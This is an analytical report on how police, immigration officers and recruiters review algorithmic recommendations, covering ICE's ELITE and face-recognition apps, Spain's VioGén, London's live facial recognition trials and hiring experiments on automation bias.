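In an Oregon lawsuit, an ICE deportation officer testified that ELITE shows officers how many people are living in an area and how likely they are to be there. Laperruque reports that the officer said one of the raids before the court was based on an "ELITE lead", but did not know what data or evidence the system's recommendations came from. Other testimony, which Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* quotes from the judge's opinion, described ELITE leads as "generally speaking" not accurate. The map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, so even a naturalised US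 citizen could have one.

The lead plaintiff appears in court papers as M-J-M-A-. ICE arrested her in the town of Woodburn on 30 October 2025 and took her to a detention facility in Washington state the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Biometric Update's account of the opinion allows a fairly full reconstruction of the operation:

1. After "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office, agents went to an apartment complex. One of them called it "target rich", because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus.
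2. Agents read out number plates at random, and a colleague ran them through a database.
3. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list. They followed it without confirming who was driving.
4. An officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app. It returned a "similar person", and the officer wasn't sure whether it was her. A second search returned someone else.

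People took every one of these steps, but they relied mostly on the software and databases to decide where to go and which vehicle to follow. The agents were also in a hurry. One testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

US immigration law lets officers arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. On 27 February 2026 the judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that ICE had a practice of making these arrests without judging whether the person was likely to escape. His preliminary injunction requires the arresting agent to make that judgment for each person before the arrest. It also requires regular reports on warrantless arrests in Oregon, but it does not ban either piece of software.

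Government lawyers answered that ICE's acting director had dealt with the matter in a January memo, which told agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what agents had been doing on the street. ICE has appealed against the injunction and a later order that certified two classes of plaintiffs, according to *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons* by Public Citizen, which represents the plaintiffs in the appeal.

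Laperruque concludes that the AI rating drove ICE's actions. The officer's testimony supports this for the choice of location. But the judge found that officers targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there, so ELITE may have added little to what they already believed.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and CBP, doesn't class ELITE as a high-impact use of AI. Under the official test, quoted in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), a use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (2025), an entry in its inventory of AI uses, says the AI extracts addresses from hard-to-read records such as rap sheets and warrants. If the AI's work is clerical, as this description suggests, the rating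 is easier to defend. But the rating covers only the part of the tool that counts as AI, and the officers in Oregon acted on what the whole tool showed them.

### When a face match outranks a birth certificate

DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as high-impact. According to DHS's *Mobile Fortify* (2025), the app helps officers with limited information confirm people's identities in the field. FedScoop reports that ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025.

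The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises an internal privacy document that sets out how agents use the app. The agent photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If there is no match, the agent can take contactless fingerprints with the phone and compare them with a much larger government database. Agents may scan citizens as well as foreigners, and the person has no opportunity to refuse. DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, including pictures that match nobody.

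How an agent should respond to a match is disputed. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. This is a politician's account of what officials said, so it is weaker evidence than a written order. If it is accurate, ICE has automated the decision by rule, as some Polish managers did when they forbade advisers to override the job-seeker categories.

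The Oregon testimony contradicts any claim that the matches are definitive. The app gave two different names for M-J-M-A-, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Kasubhai noted that only fingerprinting could have established her identity with certainty. The officer who scanned her evidently didn't treat the first result as definitive. She was already in custody when she was scanned, so the false matches can't be why agents first detained her.

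In two statements about Mobile Fortify, DHS did not explain how much weight an officer should give a match from the app. In October 2025 it told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP confirmed that its agents were using the app. In a later statement to NPR (2026), DHS said that the app doesn't scrape social media or rely on publicly available data.

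The last known DHS policy on face recognition barred officers from using an identification as the sole basis for enforcement, according to a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group. That rule may no longer apply. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a WIRED report that DHS approved the app after removing department-wide limits on face recognition. By then ICE had used it 100,000 times. A summary of the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* says the app went into the field while still in beta testing. The bill would limit use of the app to ports of entry.

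CBP's Mobile Identify, an app for local police who help with immigration enforcement, scanned a face and then displayed an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go. Officers can question the identity that Mobile Fortify returns, but with Mobile Identify they could only choose whether to follow the instruction. CBP withdrew Mobile Identify in December 2025, but ICE has a similar app that it could offer to more than 1,000 state and local agencies.

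### England and Wales

British police forces use many such tools, and the public often learns about them late. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) cites the research project Probable Futures, which mapped more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales. That count covers all kinds of police AI, so it doesn't show how many tools influence whom officers stop or arrest. Cardoso works for Liberty, a civil liberties group that wants a new law on police technology.

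The most detailed example is in Bristol, where the city council and Avon and Somerset Police built models that gave risk scores to adults and children. Liberty's journalists found that the underlying database held data on more than 90% of the city's population, including mental health records, housing status and free school meals. The authorities quietly shut down two of the models after years of use, having found the scores inaccurate and "not fit for operational use". Avon and Somerset Police said they had an ethics group to review their AI systems, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had never met, because the force had not identified a model that raised ethical issues.

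Chatbots have added another way for unchecked output to influence police decisions. In 2025 West Midlands Police banned fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, partly because of false information about violence at a match in Amsterdam. Microsoft's Copilot had generated the information, and officers had not properly checked it.

The government has created a new body, Police.AI, which Cardoso welcomes because she thinks it has the expertise to scrutinise police systems. She argues that it also needs the power to regulate them, and that forces should have to show that a tool is effective and safe before they get money for it. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argued in a speech in June 2026 that forces shouldn't have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology. Cardoso agrees that waiting each time would be impractical,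 and would prefer one general law that covers new tools as they appear.

For most street searches, officers in England and Wales need reasonable grounds for suspicion, based on facts, information or intelligence. But a uniformed officer can stop any vehicle without suspecting anything. British police can therefore stop a flagged car without first finding a violation such as an obstructed plate, although they do need grounds to search it.

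### The handoff problem

Joh calls the passage from a machine's output to an officer's action the "handoff problem", and in the National Academies proceedings she places the difficulty at the interface between the technology and the police. An officer who has seen several forecasts for one part of town may start to focus on it even on days when there is no forecast. The developers didn't intend this, and the officer is not acting on an observation, a tip or a current prediction. Joh (2022) points out in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* that people seldom comply perfectly with machines, so it would be surprising if officers simply followed the software's output.

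The law gives officers limited help in deciding when to act on a prediction. In the US, the Constitution's Fourth Amendment allows a stop if the officer has "reasonable suspicion", judged on all the circumstances, that the person is involved in a crime. The Supreme Court has declined to set a numerical threshold. Joh expects courts to treat predictions as one more circumstance to weigh, like tips and observations, and so doubts that the Fourth Amendment will restrain their use much. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that a likelihood score doesn't by itself establish that someone is present at an address. The two views are compatible, since a score may count towards suspicion without being enough to justify a search.

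An officer who is told that a car is suspicious, but not why, may follow it on a public road, look up the plate or talk to a driver who is willing to talk. Under the Supreme Court's *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the officer may also stop the car at another agency's request, but only if that agency had facts that justified suspicion. A court can't check whether the agency had those facts if it never learns of the request. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras.

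The easiest way for police to act on a flag is to wait for the driver to commit a traffic offence. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a stop for a real traffic violation is lawful whatever the officer's motive, so the flag needs no legal justification at first. But under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), officers may not prolong the stop to investigate something else unless they have reasonable suspicion. Gutierrez Lugo consented to a search. If a driver doesn't, the officer needs facts beyond the traffic offence.

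A model's reported accuracy rate may not help much in deciding whether its prediction justifies a search. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* describes a hypothetical officer who stops a car for rolling through a stoplight and learns that a model, known to be 80% accurate, predicts that the car contains drugs. She searches the boot and finds them. The article examines whether the prediction could have given her probable cause, the higher standard that such a search requires.

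The answer depends partly on what "80% accurate" means. If it means that four in five flagged cars contain drugs, the officer has strong evidence. But it could mean that the model classifies 80% of all cars correctly. Suppose one car in 100 carries drugs, and the model is right about 80% of the cars with drugs and 80% of those without. Among 10,000 cars, it will flag 80 of the 100 that carry drugs and 1,980 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about one flagged car in 26 will contain drugs.

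An officer therefore needs to know how often past flags of this kind have proved right and the reasons for this one. If Babb had known only that Schott's car had made an overnight trip towards the border, he could have asked about the trip and accepted a business meeting as the explanation. An officer who knows only that a system flagged a driver can't tell which answer should settle the matter, and may keep going until everything has been searched.

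Officers can also act on a prediction without learning how uncertain it is. In October 2025, a surveillance camera outside a Baltimore high school misidentified a bag of Doritos in 17-year-old Taki Allen's pocket as a gun. Police arrived with weapons drawn, forced Allen to his knees and handcuffed him. Policing Insight explains that once a system signals a threat, people decide how to respond without asking how certain it is.

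A slower kind of prediction leaves people time to ask for reasons. Researchers at Rutgers University in Newark, New Jersey, mapped where gun violence was concentrated and showed the maps to residents, who discussed why so much of it happened near small grocery shops. The residents interviewed owners and customers, and the project then installed street lighting. According to Nancy La Vigne, who described the project at the National Academies workshop, some violent crimes became less common afterwards, including in some areas with these shops. Her account doesn't show that the lighting caused the fall, but the project acted on the prediction without stopping anyone.

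## Do people who review hiring recommendations catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, but they accept many others and add some of their own. Results differ sharply between studies. In an American experiment, people choosing between equally qualified applicants copied a simulated AI's racial bias almost exactly. In a European experiment, HR and banking professionals chose the applicant their AI recommended only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

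### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, can lead a recruiter to act on bad advice or overlook a problem the tool didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes it largely to mental shortcuts, which lead users to miss signs of an error or assume the system's judgment is better than theirs. The bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result.

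Agreement with the AI doesn't by itself prove automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure, which counts cases where a person reaches the right answer alone and then switches to the AI's wrong one. None of the hiring experiments below recorded a reviewer's own opinion of an applicant before showing the AI's, so they can't distinguish automation bias from reasonable trust.

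A score can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A recruiter who sees "42% match" before opening a CV may read it for weaknesses. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, warns that reviewers may focus on confirming the score, and that the reasons a tool gives can look authoritative even when they are unsupported.

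Many reviewers never reach the applicants the machine got wrong. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on work with the HR department of a large European company. Its HR officers sometimes searched the whole list of candidates and sometimes only part of it, and they mainly looked for people who met the minimum requirements. An officer who stops after finding enough of them may never read the best candidate's application. The officers chose the order themselves and could, for example, sort by surname. If an AI ranks the list instead, reviewers are likely to miss anyone it wrongly places near the bottom.

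Alvarez and colleagues also simulated a screener who gets tired, and found that this screener treats similar candidates differently depending on their place in the list. The researchers built the tiredness into the simulation, so it can't show how much fatigue affects real recruiters. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, had human participants choose candidates in a simulation of hiring on the freelancing site TaskRabbit. Rankings designed to be fairer generally led participants to select more candidates from under-represented groups, which suggests that order matters, but the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

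The HR officers at the European company aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, some experiments found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, and others found that they relied on it less.

Reviewers may also follow a recommendation they disagree with, because overriding it is risky for them. If a recruiter overrides the tool and the new employee turns out badly, the recruiter has to explain why. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this risk. In its example, a judge believes a defendant is low-risk but is reluctant to release them against an algorithm's advice, for fear of repercussions. In the model, such fear makes people follow recommendations more often, even though the advice hasn't changed what they believe. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory study suggesting that people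 can shift blame for a bad outcome more easily after delegating a task to a machine than after delegating it to another person.

Some mistakes would be hard to spot even for a careful reviewer who is willing to disagree with the machine. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four large language models on choosing the better of two CVs. All four picked the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models picked the weaker CV more than half the time. A recruiter who received only the winning CV could not tell from it that the order had decided the result.

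### How many mistakes survive

A simple formula shows how these problems combine. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that a person actually reads, and *d* the chance that the person spots an error once they have read it. The share of all cases in which a machine error survives is:

*e* × (1 − *r* × *d*)

Suppose a tool gets 100 out of 1,000 applicants wrong, and a recruiter reads 30 of those 100 cases and corrects 15 of them. That leaves 85 errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%.

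Training the recruiter to spot every error would only bring this down to 7%, because 70 of the 100 wrong results would still go unread. Having the recruiter read every application with the same skill as before would bring it down to 5%.

The formula leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose the recruiter also reads 30% of the 900 correct results and wrongly overturns one in ten of them. That adds 27 errors, while the review removes 15, so the employer would make fewer mistakes without the review. In this example, the review reduces the total number of errors only if the recruiter wrongly overturns fewer than one in 18 of the correct results they read.

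### Copying a biased AI

The largest experiment on racially biased hiring advice showed reviewers the applications directly, so it mostly tests whether people resist a bad recommendation once they see it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios, completed by 528 of them and covering 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

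In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group: Black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and memberships of student or cultural groups indicated race. ChatGPT had written the work histories, and the researchers used ratings from 40 other people to select four of similar quality for each job. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, participants had therefore chosen either two white candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse.

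Participants first chose without AI, then saw three sets of simulated recommendations in random order: neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group. The researchers set the moderate bias to the rate they measured in three real language models, which favoured white candidates about three-quarters of the time. They also tested the same degree of bias in the other direction. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

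The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white candidates than non-white ones.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

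Without AI, participants chose fairly evenly, and the gap between 41% and 54% for low-status jobs was not statistically significant. With a moderately biased AI, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did. When the bias was severe, they resisted it slightly but still sided with the AI about 90% of the time for high-status jobs.

Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. For high-status jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 45% less likely to favour white candidates when a severely biased AI favoured non-white candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant hardly changed their choices when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but changed their choices by 49% on average when the bias went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar bias more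 easily.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test is meant to detect unconscious associations, in this case between race and status, by measuring how quickly people sort words and pictures. These participants were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs. The University of Washington, where three of the four researchers work, announced that bias had dropped by 13%. That claim is too strong, because none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

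The participants were not professional recruiters, although many had some hiring experience, and it made no measurable difference. A more important limit is that the four main candidates were equally qualified by design. Someone who can't choose between two good CVs might sensibly use the AI's opinion as a tie-breaker, and no single choice would then be a mistake. The harm comes when the AI's opinion settles thousands of ties the same way. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught that error.

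### Recruiters who could search for themselves

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, based on records of real vacancies from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can check or skip.

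Recruiters completed 66,654 jobs with this system between April 2023 and July 2025. The researchers analysed the 58,765 jobs that only one recruiter had worked on. Recruiters checked the AI's list for 37,070 of these and skipped it for the other 21,695.

For each approach, the researchers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means the rates were equal, and 0.8 means women were selected at four-fifths the rate of men. The figures for AI alone are hypothetical and assume that Jobindex automatically contacted the candidates at the top of the list.

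| Who chose the candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiters and AI together | 0.854 |
| – candidates chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The combination produced the most balanced lists, though they still favoured men. It beat recruiters working alone by a modest 0.041. The paper's text gives this gap as 0.063, but that figure matches the table's gap between recruiters working alone and the searches they made after checking the list.

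It is hard to tell whether the AI caused the improvement, because recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, and the gender ratio varied greatly between types of job. Suppose recruiters always achieve a ratio of 0.9 for office jobs and 0.6 for building jobs, with or without AI. If office jobs make up 80% of the jobs for which they use the AI and 60% of the others, the average ratios will be 0.84 and 0.78. The AI would appear to improve the ratio by 0.06 even though it had no effect. To rule this out, Jobindex would have to decide at random which jobs came with recommendations.

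A comparison within the same jobs avoids this problem and gives better evidence about human review. When recruiters checked the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, while the people the recruiters picked had a ratio of 0.791. Recruiters reading further down the list wouldn't explain the difference, because the full list of 100 was even less balanced than the top. The recruiters therefore seem to have corrected part of the AI's imbalance.

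How they did so is less clear. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they can't have just counted the women. They may have picked up other clues to gender, or valued different things in a CV than the algorithm did. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned biases from the period when recruiters could see names and photos.

A balanced list can still contain the wrong people. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies, which is reassuring. But the study can't show how many mistakes about individual candidates the recruiters caught, because Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired and 71% of the candidates its recruiters contacted never replied.

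### Does a better AI make reviewers careless?

To count such mistakes, researchers need to know the right answer for each applicant. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua built job applications from an international survey of adults that had also tested their mathematical ability, so he had that answer. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge which applicants were good enough at maths for a software job.

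He expected a better AI to make recruiters less careful, and explained why with a simple model. In the model, checking an application takes effort but always reveals the right answer. A recruiter who doesn't check follows the AI and risks a mistake, so recruiters check only when that risk outweighs the effort. Suppose checking is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10%. If the AI has a 15% chance of being wrong about each applicant, the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If a better AI has an 8% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks nobody, and 8% of the decisions are wrong.

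In the experiment, some recruiters worked without AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. Each recruiter assessed 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 that counted.

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 seconds for those with the 85% AI and 20 for those with none. Recruiters with the weaker AI followed its advice about 53% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with the 85% AI.

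The effect on their accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters were right about 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the 85% AI and 75.4% with the 75% AI. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. That difference was larger on a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, but it was still only borderline statistically significant.

Popular accounts have overstated the results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the experiment, they made slightly better ones. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in tone as well as accuracy. Recruiters read that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates one AI had selected, but only "pleased" with the other's. Either difference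 could have affected how much care they took.

Collins highlights the comparison with the AI working alone. Out of 1,000 applications, the AI that was 85% accurate would have got about 150 wrong by itself. When recruiters made the final decision, there were about 256 errors. They may have caught some of the AI's mistakes, but they overturned many more of its correct answers. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right departed from its advice about 15% of the time.

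Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among online workers who read short biographies and picked out the people in a given occupation, such as surgeons. Alone, the workers identified 52% to 61% of them, depending on the occupation. A neural network alone identified 79% to 89%, but workers who had its advice identified only 61% to 70%. When the advice was random, the workers did about as well as they had without any. They seem to have noticed that the random advice was useless, but they struggled to tell when a good model was right. Advice from some models reduced gender bias in the workers' choices, while advice from others increased it.

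Overrides can also go wrong in real workplaces. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who appeared to override a test's recommendations more often hired worse workers on average.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether HR and banking professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. By then, 528 members of the public had already acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

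The researchers trained two kinds of AI to predict how well the applicants would do. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, among other characteristics. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI didn't use gender or nationality. Professionals with an AI knew which kind they had and whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

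The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had. The researchers therefore conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

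The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Those without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI tended to favour men. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. An AI can therefore shift the overall result even if people often reject its advice, because the advice they do accept all moves their choices in the same direction.

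This may explain why the Commission's own accounts can seem inconsistent. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, and concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Both descriptions fit the data because the professionals didn't follow either kind of AI very often, and followed both equally.

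### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the professionals in the Commission's study already had opinions of their own. They stated which characteristics they preferred before they saw any applicants, and the applicants differed in visible ways, such as education and interview score, so the professionals could apply their own preferences and disregard the AI. The American participants had to choose between candidates of equal quality, so many of them probably had no strong opinion to set against the recommendation.

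Reviewers also had different options if they were dissatisfied with the AI. A Jobindex recruiter could skip the list or search the whole database, and looked at an average of about 106 CVs per job. The American participants had to fill three interview places from the five CVs they were given. Jobindex's most balanced results came from searches recruiters ran after checking the AI's list, which suggests access to other candidates may matter as much as the power to reject a recommendation.

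To tell the machine's mistakes from its correct answers, a reviewer probably also needs information that the machine lacks, or needs to use the same information better. Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged maths ability less accurately than either of the imperfect AIs in his study, so it isn't surprising that they overturned many correct recommendations. A manager who has worked in a team for ten years may have a better chance of spotting a suitable candidate whom the software has scored badly.

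The studies also measured different things. A reviewer could make a list more balanced while choosing less able people, or improve accuracy while passing on a racial bias. No single experiment has varied all of these features. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing reviewers who have no AI, reviewers who see only the AI's prediction, and reviewers who also see the evidence behind it. Researchers should also check whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others.

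Most importantly, nearly all the experiments gave reviewers a manageable number of applicants and required a decision on each set or each person. This made *r* in the formula close to 100%, and the experiments tested *d*. In the ICO's red, amber and green case, the manager only glanced at the applicants rated red, so *r* was close to zero for the people who most needed a second opinion.

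## Do police officers check what the machine tells them?

Police officers reject some of the machine's suggestions, but how often varies greatly. During trials in London, officers dismissed more than a third of the face matches that researchers watched them review. Spanish police kept the software's rating in a reported 95% of domestic violence cases. After a face match, American detectives have obtained arrest warrants for people who were hundreds of miles from the crime. Other officers barely use the software's output.

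### How much the check must sort out

An invented example shows how hard the officer's task can be. Suppose 1,000,000 vehicles pass a network of cameras and 100 of them carry contraband. The software flags 90% of those 100 and 1% of the rest, which gives 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, so an officer who reviewed ten flags a day would see a correct one about every 11 days.

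Even if officers checked the flags fairly well, most of the drivers they stopped would be innocent. An officer who dismissed 90% of the false flags, but also 10% of the correct ones, would stop 81 vehicles with contraband and about 1,000 without. For half of the stops to be correct, without missing any of the 90 correctly flagged vehicles, the officer would have to dismiss about 99% of the false flags, usually before speaking to the drivers.

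### Spain's domestic violence scores

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner or former partner, the police ask her a set of questions, for example about money problems and controlling behaviour. They enter her answers in a system called VioGén, which gives each answer a preset weight and adds up the weights, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. VioGén uses classical statistics rather than machine learning. The resulting risk level shapes the protection she gets. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

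VioGén's designers intended the risk level as a recommendation, and officers can raise it if they think the woman is in more danger than it indicates. Eticas reports that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases, and concludes that the algorithm in effect makes the decision. AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a 2014 study, so it may no longer hold. A high rate of agreement also doesn't by itself show that officers had stopped checking. Officers can only raise the level, so the 95% may also include cases in which they thought it was too high.

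In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later. The article also credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks overall.

Officers would struggle to spot ratings that are too low even if they questioned every one. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes Interior Ministry figures showing that about 14% of women rated low-risk later reported further harm. An officer responsible for 100 women rated low-risk would have to work out which 14 or so needed a higher level. Raising all 100 would spread protection more thinly across a national caseload of about 92,000.

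Eticas, which audits algorithms, offered in 2018 to examine VioGén confidentially and for free, but the ministry didn't approve the proposal. The group then reverse-engineered the system using public records and interviews with survivors. It found that 71 of the women murdered by partners or former partners between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse. VioGén had rated those of the 71 in its records as "negligible" or "medium" risk, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Deaths alone can't show how often VioGén is wrong, because they leave out any women whom a high rating saved.

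The Spanish government announced an overhaul in January 2025. The new version no longer rates anyone as "no risk" and requires more detailed information from the police, according to StopVAW's *Spain* (2025), a summary by a women's rights website. A new national instruction also replaced the procedure for assessing and managing risk, and Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) describes towns in Navarre signing new agreements with the police to match it. More detailed information may improve the score, and officers who gather it may know the case better, but neither change guarantees that they will question the score more often.

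### London's cameras in 2018 and 2019

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six tests, which researchers observed from the control rooms and the street, and analyses 42 alerts.

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
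| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match proved wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match proved right | 8 |

The officers' check helped, but most of the people they stopped were still the wrong ones. Eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were verifiably correct, compared with eight of the 22 stops (36%). Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose matches the officers rejected, so the study can't show how many wanted people the officers let go.

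Officers became more sceptical as the trials went on. At the first two observed deployments, in Stratford, they accepted all five alerts they could act on, and all five were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third deployment, in Soho in December 2018. The next day they rejected six of nine, including two in which the software had matched people of different sexes.

Senior officers had given them mixed messages. They stressed at every briefing that an alert alone never confirmed an identity, but at one briefing an officer also called the system "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Such overconfidence was more common at the early deployments.

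The working arrangements also favoured stopping people. Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether the match was credible. The officers tried to stop the person each time, even if the control room went on to reject the match. At the final deployment, the control-room staff adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed among themselves.

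By then, officers on the street had handheld devices that showed them the alerts, partly so that they could act as a second check. They never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but they often overruled decisions not to. Officers made the decisive choice in at least five stops. Three of these were of the wrong person, and the control room had already dismissed those matches. The other two were of the right person, but the control room had wrongly dismissed one of them.

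### London's cameras now

The system now makes far fewer mistakes. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists 2,077 alerts in 203 deployments in the year to September 2025, so the ten false alerts described earlier amount to about one in 200. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026), a log of every deployment up to 16 October, lists about 2,900 alerts, of which the force confirmed 17 as false. The score needed to trigger an alert is now 0.64, up from 0.55 in the trials, though scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable.

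Officers don't arrest everyone the cameras correctly identify. In Ilford on 6 January 2026, 12 correct alerts led to seven arrests and two other outcomes, and officers took no action on the remaining three. The log doesn't record why, but some people are on the watchlist because of court-imposed conditions, and officers may find that they are complying.

These figures are weak evidence of how carefully officers compare the faces. An officer who accepted every alert in the 2026 log without looking would have been right more than 99% of the time. Rare errors may make people less watchful, like the recruiters who spent less time on each application when they had a better AI. Officers may also act on a match they doubt, as they did with Shaun Thompson. South East Londoner reported that they held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents.

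The results also depend on where the police put the cameras. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and the police made 173 arrests. Rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces in their own trial, but got one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, with staff watching remotely and officers on the ground. This again separates the people who review the images from the officers who meet passers-by.

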